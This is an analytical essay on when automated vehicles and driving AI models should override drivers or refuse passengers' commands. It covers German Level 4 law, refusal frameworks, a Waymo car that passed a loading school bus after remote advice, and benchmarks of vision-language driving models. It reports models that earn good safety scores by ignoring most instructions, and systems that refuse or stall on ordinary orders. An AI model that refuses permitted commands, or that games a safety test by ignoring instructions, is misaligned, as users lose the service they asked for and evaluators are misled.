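In *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, the computer scientist Ajit Narayanan (2019) describes a program he designed to weigh the danger against the driver's autonomy. One part scores whether taking control is right, meaning that the danger creates a duty to act. The other scores whether taking control is good, given its effect on the driver's autonomy. A controller then combines the two scores.

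The program takes three readings and uses fuzzy logic, which lets a reading count as partly low-risk and partly high-risk. The distance and lane readings run from 1 to 10, and higher numbers mean the car is closer to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane.

| Reading | Low-risk value falls from 1 to 0 | High-risk value rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | between 5 and 6 | between 5 and 6 |
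| Lane | between 8 and 9 | between 7 and 8 |
| Speed | between 40 and 80 mph | between 40 and 80 mph |

Each part has only two rules. If all three readings are high-risk, taking control is both right and good. If all three are low-risk, taking control is both wrong and bad. A rule applies only as strongly as its weakest condition.

Suppose a driver is driving at 70 mph with a distance reading of 7 and a lane reading of 8.5. Her high-risk values are 1 for distance, 1 for lane and 0.75 for speed, so the rule in favour of taking control has a strength of 0.75. Her low-risk values are 0, 0.5 and 0.25, so the opposite rule has a strength of 0. With Narayanan's settings, the program converts these strengths into scores of about 7.6 for "right" and 6.8 for "good", and the controller combines them into about 6.5. The car should take control because the result is 6 or more.

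If the same driver is perfectly centred in her lane, with a lane reading of 3, the high-risk value for lane drops to 0, which disables the first rule. The low-risk value for distance is still 0, which disables the second. Both scores then default to 5.5, the middle of the scale, and the program classifies the situation as a grey area. The car therefore does nothing as she speeds towards the back of a lorry.

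More rules could fix that. A deeper problem is that the "good" score contains no information about the driver. It uses the same readings and risk thresholds as the "right" score, so the two rise and fall together and can't represent a conflict between safety and autonomy. To represent one, the "good" score would need to include, for example, whether the driver has noticed the lorry or how long the car would keep control.

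Narayanan also ran the program in simulation and had an algorithm learn rules from 308 samples of its output. Under the learned rule, the car should take control from a distance reading of 5, a lane reading of about 8 and a speed of 66 mph. He hopes a system that generates its own training data will pick up fewer human prejudices, but the learned rules mostly reproduce the thresholds he chose, which he says are only for demonstration. He would use the same rules to decide when to hand control back, again without checking whether the driver is fit to take it.

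### The guardian angel experiment

*Designing a Guardian Angel*, presented in 2018, examines how drivers react to losing control to the vehicle. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, from the car supplier Bosch, Ulm University and a media university in Stuttgart, tested 12 men and 12 women in a driving simulator. The participants came from Bosch and a nearby university, and all but one said they had a strong affinity for technology.

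Each participant drove two routes. On the first, a police car sped across a T-junction just as the participant pulled away from the stop line, and the simulated car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the second, the researchers asked participants to photograph the scenery and text a friend, so that they missed a road sign. The car then braked hard and turned left at the last moment to save them a detour. During each intervention, half the participants heard beeps and the other half heard a spoken explanation of what the car was doing.

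After the near-crash, 23 of the 24 participants said they would like such a function in their own car. The other believed he had been in control of the situation. Opinions on the sudden left turn were mixed, and one participant objected that it felt like an emergency. Most preferred the spoken explanation. Almost all also wanted a warning beforehand, which may be impossible in a real emergency.

The approval was weaker than it looks. In a later questionnaire about automated driving in general, only eight participants favoured giving the car control in critical situations. Ten said it would depend on the situation, and six wanted to drive without automation. The simulated car had also been right every time, so nobody experienced a mistake such as braking for a shadow, and 14 participants said they would stop using the technology if it behaved erratically. The study therefore shows that people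 like a system that makes no mistakes, but the systems they will be able to buy will make some.

One participant feared that relying on the system would erode their driving skills. Sparrow and Howard expect automation in general to have this effect, since people who seldom drive get little practice. A driver whose system intervenes once a year still gets plenty of practice, but she may text more while driving because she has the system.

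A camera pointed at the pedals showed that most participants kept pressing the accelerator while the car was braking for the police car. They had left their feet where they were rather than deciding to drive on. During the unexpected left turn, by contrast, people steered, braked or accelerated against the car. If pressing the accelerator always cancelled an intervention, many drivers in the first situation would have cancelled the braking that saved them.

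### Emergency braking and the wrong pedal

Most new cars already have a limited safeguard against driver error, automatic emergency braking. It estimates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If the obstacle is 30 metres away and the car is approaching it at 15 metres a second, the driver has two seconds. The system warns her and, if she doesn't respond, applies the brakes.

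The driver can still overrule the automatic braking. The European rules for buses and lorries in EUR-Lex let the driver take control at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or pushing the accelerator all the way down. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers cars and vans, likewise requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking with an action that shows awareness of the emergency. Given what happened in the simulator, requiring more than a foot resting on the pedal is sensible.

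The text of Regulation No. 152 reproduced by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, warns that false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. A driver who does so after a needless stop won't have the system's protection if a child runs into the road a month later. Regulators are still working on the problem, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.

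In the United States, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal on 24 November 2026 to give major carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet a stricter braking standard. The standard requires systems to work at up to 90 mph, but in early tests, 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

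*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the same government is speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a robotaxi carries far more expensive sensors than a family car. Still, it is reasonable to ask how many pedestrians will die because of the delay, since drivers will go on failing to see them for two more years.

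Pressing the wrong pedal creates an exception to the kick-down rule. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may press harder as the car speeds up, which looks just like a deliberate override. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* describes a regulation under which cars use sensors to detect objects in front and behind, and prevent sudden unwanted acceleration. Japan proposed it because older drivers there are eight times more likely than other age groups to make this mistake. The regulation, No. 175, has been in force since June 2025, according to the United Nations (2024) treaty record. EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* reports that amendments adopted in 2025 extended it to cars already creeping when the driver hits the pedal.

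Blocking the accelerator when a driver has pressed it instead of the brake is the easiest intervention to justify, because the driver wants the car to stop. Hardly anyone has a good reason to floor the accelerator from a standstill with a wall a metre ahead. At 100 km/h, the same press might be an attempt to get away from a skidding lorry, so it makes sense for a car to override it in a car park but not on a motorway.

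### Cars that detect a drunk driver

In November 2021, the US Congress ordered NHTSA to require new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The technology must work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. Critics call it a "kill switch". The standard was due by November 2024, but the law allows an extension of up to three years. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had not issued any regulations by late October 2026.

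In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block funding for the mandate, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. That spring, Congressmen Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026) offered amendments to repeal the mandate. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects social media claims about mandatory kill switches in 2027 cars.

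The third-party argument is very strong for drunk driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reports that 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all US traffic deaths. The obstacle is detecting impairment accurately. Engineers are developing breath and touch sensors that measure alcohol, and cameras that check the driver's eyes and face for signs of impairment, but no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit.

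Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. This seems too low, since one error per 1,000 trips would come to 227 million. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving a year. A system that identified both drunk and sober drivers correctly 99.9% of the time would stop nearly all of those episodes, but it would also stop about 227 million trips by sober drivers, almost two-thirds of all the trips it stopped.

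The system may still be worth using despite these mistaken stops. If it prevented all 12,429 deaths at 99.9% accuracy, it would stop about 18,000 sober trips for each life saved. NHTSA puts the cost of a traffic death at about $14.1 million, so the benefits would outweigh the harm if a mistaken stop cost less than about $770 on average. Many would cost no more than a taxi fare. At 99% accuracy, the break-even cost falls to about $77, and NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere near 99.9%.

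The average harm from these errors also obscures the worst cases. Wrongly stopping a sober driver from starting the car is a nuisance outside an office, but it could be deadly for a woman escaping a violent partner. The system might also stop the same people repeatedly, for instance if its camera mistakes a drooping eyelid for drunkenness. Any such system needs an override for sober drivers, though an easy one would help drunk drivers too.

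Timing also matters. Before a drunk person has driven off, the car only has to stay parked, which NHTSA considers likely to work. Once the car is moving, it has to intervene, and the agency warns that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. An ordinary car may be unable to pull over safely by itself. A Level 4 car could avoid the problem by driving the person home.

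### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have decades of experience with software that limits what a trained operator can do. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's sidestick. When the system is working normally, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling the aircraft or exceeding a load of 2.5 times normal gravity. Maurer and colleagues call this "hard automation".

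Boeing has traditionally given the pilot the final say. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, and past 35 degrees of bank they push back towards level flight. This is a soft limit, because a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it. Much like the kick-down in a car, the extra force separates a deliberate decision from a slip.

The argument for soft limits is that an emergency may require something the designers ruled out. Airliners must withstand one and a half times their design load, so an aircraft limited to 2.5 g should survive up to 3.75 g. An Airbus pilot normally can't use that reserve. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. Supporters of hard limits can reply that a protected aircraft might never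 have rolled into the dive. A hard limit also lets a pilot pull the stick all the way back in an emergency without judging where the stall begins.

Hard limits depend on accurate sensors. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched sharply downwards over the Indian Ocean because its computers acted on false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The protection system was responding to a danger that didn't exist, and more than 100 people were injured.

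Boeing's tradition did not prevent a worse failure. The company added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. The pilots had final authority in principle, but too little information and time to use it. They could counteract the software, but it started again a few seconds later, and they had to diagnose the problem while struggling to control the aircraft.

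A driver has even less time and training than a pilot, which is a reason to let a car brake hard without the driver's approval. But a car can usually end an emergency by stopping, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying, so a car's interventions can be much shorter. MCAS also suggests that if a driver deliberately cancels an intervention, the car should not repeat it based on the same sensor reading.

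## How a vehicle can check and refuse a human command

To refuse an order safely, a vehicle must work out what the person wants, check the manoeuvre against its limits and find a safe alternative. It needs the alternative because simply ignoring the order could leave it somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing. German law sets out a procedure for Level 4 vehicles in approved areas, including which orders a vehicle must obey and which it must reject.

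### The German procedure

Sections 1d to 1f of Germany's Road Traffic Act set out the procedure for checking and refusing a human command. It relies on a technical supervisor, whom the vehicle's keeper must provide and who doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

Suppose two crashed cars block the lane, and the only way past them is across a solid line. The Act provides for these steps:

1. The vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, because it could continue only by breaking traffic law (section 1e(2), no. 3).
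2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends her the data she needs to judge them (no. 4).
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and releases it if it is safe (section 1f(2)). The vehicle then drives round the crash by itself.
4. If the vehicle can't resolve a situation alone, it may instead ask the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre (section 1e(3)). Here too, the vehicle does the driving.
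5. The vehicle checks any manoeuvre that she specifies. If it would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must go into a minimal risk condition instead (section 1e(2), no. 5).

The government gave further examples in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that introduced these rules. A traffic light may be stuck on red, or a car may need to drive slowly to the next lay-by so that its passengers can get out. The government expected the vehicle to be standing safely in such cases, giving the supervisor time to look. The vehicle must handle sudden problems by itself while moving, so the procedure does not help with a red button pressed two seconds before a crash.

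The supervisor must release a proposed manoeuvre if she has enough data to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. The bill lacked the safety condition, so she would have had to release any proposal she had enough data to judge. Her review would then have added no protection, so the final Act is better.

The vehicle's own check is narrower, because no. 5 requires the vehicle to reject the supervisor's manoeuvre only if it would endanger people. An order that would only scrape a parked car could therefore pass. The Act also doesn't specify how much danger is too much, so engineers have to set a limit themselves, like the risk cap in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues.

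Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the commands that people send to the vehicle and the times at which they approve manoeuvres, so an investigator could reconstruct what the supervisor ordered. The Act does not expressly require a record of why the vehicle refused a command, which would be more useful after a wrong refusal.

### Why stop commands need less checking

Under no. 8, the supervisor and the people on board can deactivate the vehicle at any time. It must then put itself into a minimal risk condition, even if its software calculates that it shouldn't stop. The vehicle still selects where to stop, so deactivating it doesn't leave it stationary in the fast lane.

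The government's bill let only the supervisor switch off the driving function, because the government understood the Vienna Convention to require that somebody inside or outside the vehicle be able to do so. The final Act extended this power to passengers, but only the supervisor can release or specify a manoeuvre. A command to proceed therefore takes effect only if the supervisor gives it and the vehicle accepts it, while the supervisor, a passenger or the vehicle can each trigger a stop.

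This difference makes sense because a check makes mistakes too. Suppose 10 out of 100 commands are mistaken, and a check blocks eight of those but also blocks five good ones. If they are go commands, the check prevents eight bad manoeuvres and leaves five cars waiting unnecessarily. If they are stop commands, it prevents eight unnecessary stops, but also keeps five people from stopping when they have a good reason to, such as smelling smoke.

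A check on stop commands would also rely on the software that the person may be trying to switch off. If a faulty camera makes a car drive too close to cyclists, the check will use the same camera and find no reason to stop. A faulty check on a go command may still cause a crash, but the supervisor has at least looked at the scene too.

Stopping can still do harm, as the stranded cars in Wuhan showed, so a stop command that reaches a whole fleet needs strong protection against intruders. The German Act requires a vehicle to go into a minimal risk condition if someone gains unauthorised access to its radio link. This prevents an intruder from sending the car somewhere dangerous, but an intruder who only wanted to block a city's roads would succeed by causing the cars to stop.

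### Reasons for refusing

Researchers in robotics have worked on refusal for longer than lawmakers. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed that a robot put an order through five tests before accepting it:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to do it?
3. Can it do it now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do this for the person who is asking?
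5. Would doing it break any rule or norm?

The fourth test matters a great deal in a robotaxi, where the order may come from a passenger, a supervisor or a stranger in a reflective jacket. German law partly settles it in advance by letting passengers order a stop but not release a manoeuvre.

In one of Briggs and Scheutz's demonstrations, a small robot refused to walk off the edge of a table because it detected no support ahead. When the experimenter promised to catch it, it walked. Explaining a refusal lets the person supply missing information, which is useful if the information is true. If a car accepted a person's claim to see that the road was clear as readily as the robot accepted the experimenter's promise, a false claim could easily send it into oncoming traffic.

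The five tests do not settle what happens if the person still insists. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this should depend on the reason for the refusal.

| Why the machine refuses | Whether the user may overturn the refusal |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| The task is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| The task is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
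| The task is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

The machine has to justify its refusal. To overrule it, the user has to show that she is authorised to do so and agree to accept liability. If the refusal rests on law or ethics, the user and the machine must discuss it before she can overrule it. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. They conclude that a person should be able to make a machine break a norm, provided that she understands the violation and takes responsibility for it.

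Their table permits overrides for some commands and forbids them for others, though the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. Under the table, its user could insist, although the emails would harm people who had not consented. An illegal overtaking manoeuvre is usually also unsafe for others, so it falls under two rows, one that permits an override and one that forbids it.

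The order of the checks can resolve some of these cases. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest testing feasibility first, then safety, then norms and finally efficiency. If a dangerous illegal manoeuvre fails the safety test, the software never checks whether the passenger may waive the law. But if the safety test misses the danger, the software treats the manoeuvre as merely illegal and lets the passenger insist on it.

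### Accepting liability for a stranger's risk

Having the user accept liability works well when only the user bears the risk. If a passenger wants a taxi to take a rough track and agrees to pay for the damage, the owner may reasonably let her, although Slavkovik and colleagues rightly ask whose vehicle would be damaged. An adult travelling alone might also accept a bumpier or riskier ride. If her child is in the car too, her agreement doesn't cover the child.

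The argument is much weaker for people outside the vehicle. Suppose a passenger insists on a manoeuvre with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an injury that costs €500,000. The expected cost is €500, but she might take the risk if she is late for a flight, because she will probably pay nothing. If the crash happens and she has savings of €5,000, the victim is left with almost the whole loss. Insurance can pay the victim, but then insisting costs the passenger little and she has less reason to be careful. The victim has not agreed to the danger in either case, and money cannot undo a permanent injury such as the loss of a leg.

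Slavkovik and colleagues recognise this when they discuss safety. They do not let the operator overturn the refusal because workers near an industrial robot, for example, can't consent to a risk or override it as the operator can. But they do not extend this reasoning to illegal or unethical orders, which would often harm people in the same position.

Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to ordinary driving, but traffic law partly takes the place of consent. People put up with the danger from other people's cars because everyone has to follow the same rules, and they plan their own movements around those rules. A pedestrian steps out on a green signal because she expects cars to stop. A passenger who could suspend that rule by accepting liability would change the pedestrian's risk without her knowledge.

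Some illegal manoeuvres, such as crossing a solid line on a straight, empty road, put nobody else at risk. That makes an override reasonable, and the passenger's signature adds little to the justification. Nor would a signature make the manoeuvre any safer for a cyclist in the way.

Companies would also have a reason to misuse the arrangement. They could easily make a car refuse often and offer a button marked "I accept liability", which a frightened passenger would press without reading. The passenger would then take the blame as a moral crumple zone, although the company had designed both the refusal and the button. For the acceptance to be valid, the passenger would at least have to be a sober adult with time to understand the danger, and few people in an emergency meet all of these conditions.

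### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, reports that the bus was facing the other way on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop.

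The Waymo car stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

When Senator Markey questioned the seven companies a few weeks later, they all assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", and Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions. The senator's office says the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and asks whether a slow connection or an agent without an American licence was to blame. The agent was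 in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this mistake.

A more basic problem is that the car asked because it was unsure. Suppose its software put the chance that the signals were active at 60%, and suppose agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.6 × 0.02) ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) = about 3%

The software now has good reason to believe the wrong answer. If it had been 99.9% sure that the signals were active, the same calculation would have left it about 95% sure, and it would have kept its own view. But it would then have had no reason to ask an agent. The companies' assurance may therefore hold when an agent tells a car to drive into a wall that it can see, but fail on the questions they employ agents to answer.

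The check in the German Act might not have helped either, because it applies to a manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. The agent in Michigan only answered a question of fact, and the car decided what to do. Since "No" was in effect a command to go and "Yes" would have been a command to stop, the car could have accepted a "Yes" at once and required more evidence before acting on a "No". If even 3% of "No" answers were wrong, acting on them would send one car in 33 past a bus that was loading children, to save perhaps a minute of waiting.

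A second agent would help if the two made independent mistakes. By the same assumptions, two answers of "No" would reduce the chance that the signals were active to about 0.06%. But both agents would see the same pictures, so glare that hid the stop arm from one could hide it from the other. Both might also be swayed by the four drivers who had already gone past. It may be safer for the car to wait by default beside any stopped school bus until its own sensors confirm that the arms are in.

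The NTSB was still investigating the cause in September 2026. The case was one of several, and Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, writes that the Austin school district asked the company to suspend its service during school bus hours and that Waymo refused. He roughly estimates that its cars broke the school bus rule perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

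The district's request was a stop command for a whole fleet, but the district had no power to enforce it. If stopping by mistake usually does less harm than going by mistake, Waymo should have agreed. It would have lost a few hours of rides a day until it could show that the problem was fixed. Koopman suggests that states consider a system like penalty points on a driver's licence, which could force a company to suspend its service after repeated offences.

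### Three commands under both schemes

The German Act and the table by Slavkovik and colleagues agree on some commands but not others. The comparison for the bus assumes that the Texan rule applies.

| Command | German Act | Slavkovik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Make an illegal U-turn towards a hospital | The car drives on to a legal turning place | The passenger may insist if the turn endangers nobody outside |
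| Push through people who surround the car | The car refuses, even if the supervisor orders it | The car refuses, and nobody may insist |
| Pass a school bus that is loading | The car waits, and refuses the supervisor's order if it detects the danger | The passenger may insist only if the software classes the order as illegal but safe |

Slavkovik and colleagues use the U-turn as one of their examples, and in their version the passenger forces the taxi to turn. In Germany, the passenger could ask the supervisor. However, the procedure for approving an illegal manoeuvre begins when the car has no legal way to continue, and here the car can legally drive on. If the next turning place is 600 metres ahead, the detour is 1.2 kilometres, which takes about 86 seconds at 50 km/h.

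That delay usually wouldn't matter, but it could for someone in cardiac arrest, and a dialogue about the law would use up some of the time saved. The German result seems too rigid on an empty road, since a human driver in a real emergency could often justify the turn. It would be better to let the supervisor allow the turn after looking at the road, with the car still checking for traffic. Unlike the passenger, she isn't in pain, and she can call an ambulance if the passenger needs treatment before the car could get there.

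The people around the car are a harder case, and both schemes forbid the car to drive into them. This is the right default because neither the software nor a frightened passenger can reliably tell an attack from a protest. The German wording protects people in traffic and "uninvolved" people. A lawyer might argue that an attacker is neither, but an attacker standing in the road probably counts as a pedestrian, and a crowd is likely to include people who are only watching.

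Both schemes cover the danger of carrying out the order but largely leave out the danger of refusing it. If someone is breaking the window with a hammer, the passenger may be killed if the car stays where it is. The car should treat her order as a request to get away and look for any route that touches nobody, such as reversing. If there is none, it can keep the doors locked and connect her to the police. It should still not drive over people because she orders it to, even though refusing will occasionally be the wrong decision.

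Whether the vehicle obeys an order to pass the bus depends on how the software classifies that order. If no child is visible, the software may conclude that passing is illegal but safe, and according to the table, the passenger could then insist. But the law makes drivers stop because a child can run out from where nobody can see her, so the absence of a visible child is weak evidence of safety. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a machine refusing on legal grounds should also explain why the law exists. Taking that reason into account would move the bus rule into the row for danger to others. The rule against crossing a solid line on a straight, empty road could stay where it is.

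### Spoken orders

Passengers may soon give such orders in their own words. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and plain-language instructions into driving actions, and carmakers have begun to put them in customers' cars. In older designs, a rule-based planner resolved any conflict between the instruction and the scene, but the newer models have to learn from examples when to refuse an instruction.

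Ordinary driving logs are poor data for training a model to check and refuse instructions, because each scene happens only once, with one instruction and one response (*Cartender*, 2026). A model that ignores instructions, one that obeys them blindly and one that weighs them against the scene can all fit the log equally well. *Cartender* therefore uses a second model to invent alternative manoeuvres and instructions for each recorded scene, and labels those that the scene rules out.

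A model that ignores most commands can also get a good safety score, because it will seem to refuse the unsafe ones. In *Language2Drive*, You, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran models twice in the same simulated scene with opposite instructions, such as to turn left and to go straight on, both of them safe. For 93.2% of the six main models' successful runs, the model failed when given the opposite instruction. Testing only one instruction would miss this, since a model that always turns left will succeed whenever it is told to turn left.

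You and colleagues also tested the six models on six cases in which following the order literally was unsafe or impossible. Only three trials fully succeeded, all of them plain refusals. None of the 24 trials that called for a safe fallback or a modified version of the order succeeded. One model, LMDrive, stayed safe in five of its six cases but gave a proper refusal in only two. The test is small, but it suggests that these models are far from meeting the German requirement that a vehicle rejecting an order must also bring itself to a safe stop.

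Some orders are dangerous only because of what is happening on the road, such as "change to the left lane" when a lorry is already there. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 simulated routes, with such instructions timed to coincide with a hazard. Existing models did much worse when the instruction conflicted with the scene.

Xie and colleagues' own model first chooses one of three responses to an instruction: follow it at once, follow it cautiously while giving way, or override it. A second network informs this choice by predicting what would happen if the car simply obeyed. Passengers' instructions led to 38 collisions on 150 routes, down from 60 with the best version of an earlier model called SimLingo. This is a clear improvement, but the car is still nowhere near fit for the road. Xie and colleagues also tested obedience on roads without traffic, so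 that a model couldn't score well overall by ignoring every instruction.

The system with the best results, described in *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026), checks each command twice. A model first estimates the probability that the command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The car refuses the command if the probability is 80% or more, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 20% and 80%. In a set of 138 commands, this blocked all 23 unsafe ones, such as an order to run a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones.

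The other ten were borderline, with no correct answer, and the models disagreed. The system's own model, Jev, refused none and held 30% for clarification, while GPT-6-luna refused 37% and held 40%. One passenger ordered the car to stay "glued to the bumper" of the car ahead so that nobody could cut in, and Jev held the order for clarification. Asking the passenger what she means is sensible, as long as the car keeps a safe distance while it waits.

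A check on a command's wording can't catch an unsafe "drive on" beside a school bus, because the words themselves are harmless. The second check therefore predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next two seconds for each available manoeuvre. In one replayed case, a passenger asked for the left lane while another car was approaching in it at 18 metres a second. The system waited 1.5 seconds and then moved over. Delaying a command is often better than refusing it, since the passenger still gets what she wanted and the other driver doesn't have to brake.

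In simulated motorway merging, cars with these predictions collided in 2.4% of runs, compared with 26% when the same model had only a description of the scene. The system has not driven a real vehicle, and it received perfect information about every surrounding car. The two-second predictions are also too short to check a whole U-turn, and they cover only vehicles, so they would miss a child behind a bus.

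Qu and colleagues also tested what happened when passengers asked the car to pull over and stop. With a cruder prediction method, which assumed that the driver behind would never brake, the software often calculated that slowing down would cause a rear-end collision. The car stopped in only 90 of 100 cases, and on a roundabout it took 8.3 seconds instead of 2.2. With better predictions, it stopped in all 100 cases in the standard test, but fewer requests led to a full stop when the simulated drivers were more aggressive. A car should use such predictions to decide how hard to brake and where to stop, not whether to obey the passenger's order.

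## Should owners be able to set the car's ethics in advance?

A passenger who orders a car to overtake usually has only a few seconds to think, and the software has about as long to check the order. An ethics setting would let her make the choice before the trip. It is an adjustable parameter that determines how the vehicle weighs the interests of different people. Suppose the impatient driver behind the cyclist had told her car that morning that she was in a hurry. If the car had then overtaken by itself wherever the risk was low enough, she would have had no reason to grab the wheel.

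Many such settings would concern everyday driving. *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) mentions a car that takes the route with the lowest emissions, stops for an animal or slows down to let another vehicle join a busy road. But most of the debate has been about crashes that will kill somebody whatever the car does.

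### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people; in impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths; and in egoistic mode, it always protects its passengers. The user could change the setting before each trip, for example if she has a child on board.

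A car can rarely be certain who will die, so they also describe a continuous dial. Its position, x, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of the passenger's life, and a stranger's life has the weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the path with the lower result. At 0.6, the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a stranger. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian:

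cost of swerving = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

cost of driving on = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The car drives on, although an impartial car would swerve. If the pedestrian's risk were 90%, both cars would swerve. The table shows how quickly the dial's settings become extreme when driving on would certainly kill the pedestrian.

| Position of the dial | Weight of the passenger's life compared with a stranger's | The car drives on if swerving would put the passenger's risk of death above |
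|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 times | 33% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 1% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the bottom rows. They leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a setting may be.

The dial could also affect ordinary driving if engineers connected it to the planner's risk weights. In the earlier example of two paths past a cyclist, the wider path lowers the cyclist's risk slightly but raises the passenger's by more. A car that used only the dial's weights would take the close path at any position above one-third and the wider path below it. A user who set the dial with a rare crash in mind might also change how much room her car gave cyclists every day.

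The main argument for the dial is legal. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save her own life may have a defence of necessity, which can excuse harm done to escape a serious danger. A programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger, so the defence may not cover him. Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence could cover a user who sets the dial, because her own life is at stake. She might still have to pay compensation, and they expect a selfish setting to raise her insurance premium.

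This stretches the defence a long way. Courts can be lenient with a terrified driver partly because she had no time to think, whereas the user has time to think and is in no danger when she sets the dial. Germany's Ethics Commission also ruled that people who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which seems to exclude the egoistic end of the dial. The manufacturer could also be liable. Contissa and colleagues accept the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a company would be liable for designing a dial that allows an illegal choice. Lin opposes adjustable ethics in his article *Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014).

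### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that if people can choose their own settings, everyone will end up less safe, including those who choose selfishly. *Autonomous cars*, a set of seminar slides (Pan, 2022), presents their example. Three people are travelling in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the places. The cars meet in a situation where everyone in one of them will die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own passengers, one death and two deaths are equally likely, so the average is 1.5.

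Each person's chance of dying is therefore one in three under the first rule and one in two under the second. To see why people might still choose the second, suppose chance determines which of the two cars can still swerve. The table gives the risk for one traveller, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna.

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects their own car |
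|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Protect her own car | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

Johanna lowers her risk by one in six if she protects herself, whatever the others do. Her setting matters only when she is alone in the car that can swerve, because a car with two people in it protects them under either rule. But each time the selfish setting saves her, it kills the two people in the other car. Everyone else has the same incentive, so they all end up with a risk of one in two when it could have been one in three. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a law requiring every car to minimise deaths would solve it.

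Setting every car to sacrifice its own passengers would not help. A car with two people would give way to a car with one, and the average would again be 1.5 deaths.

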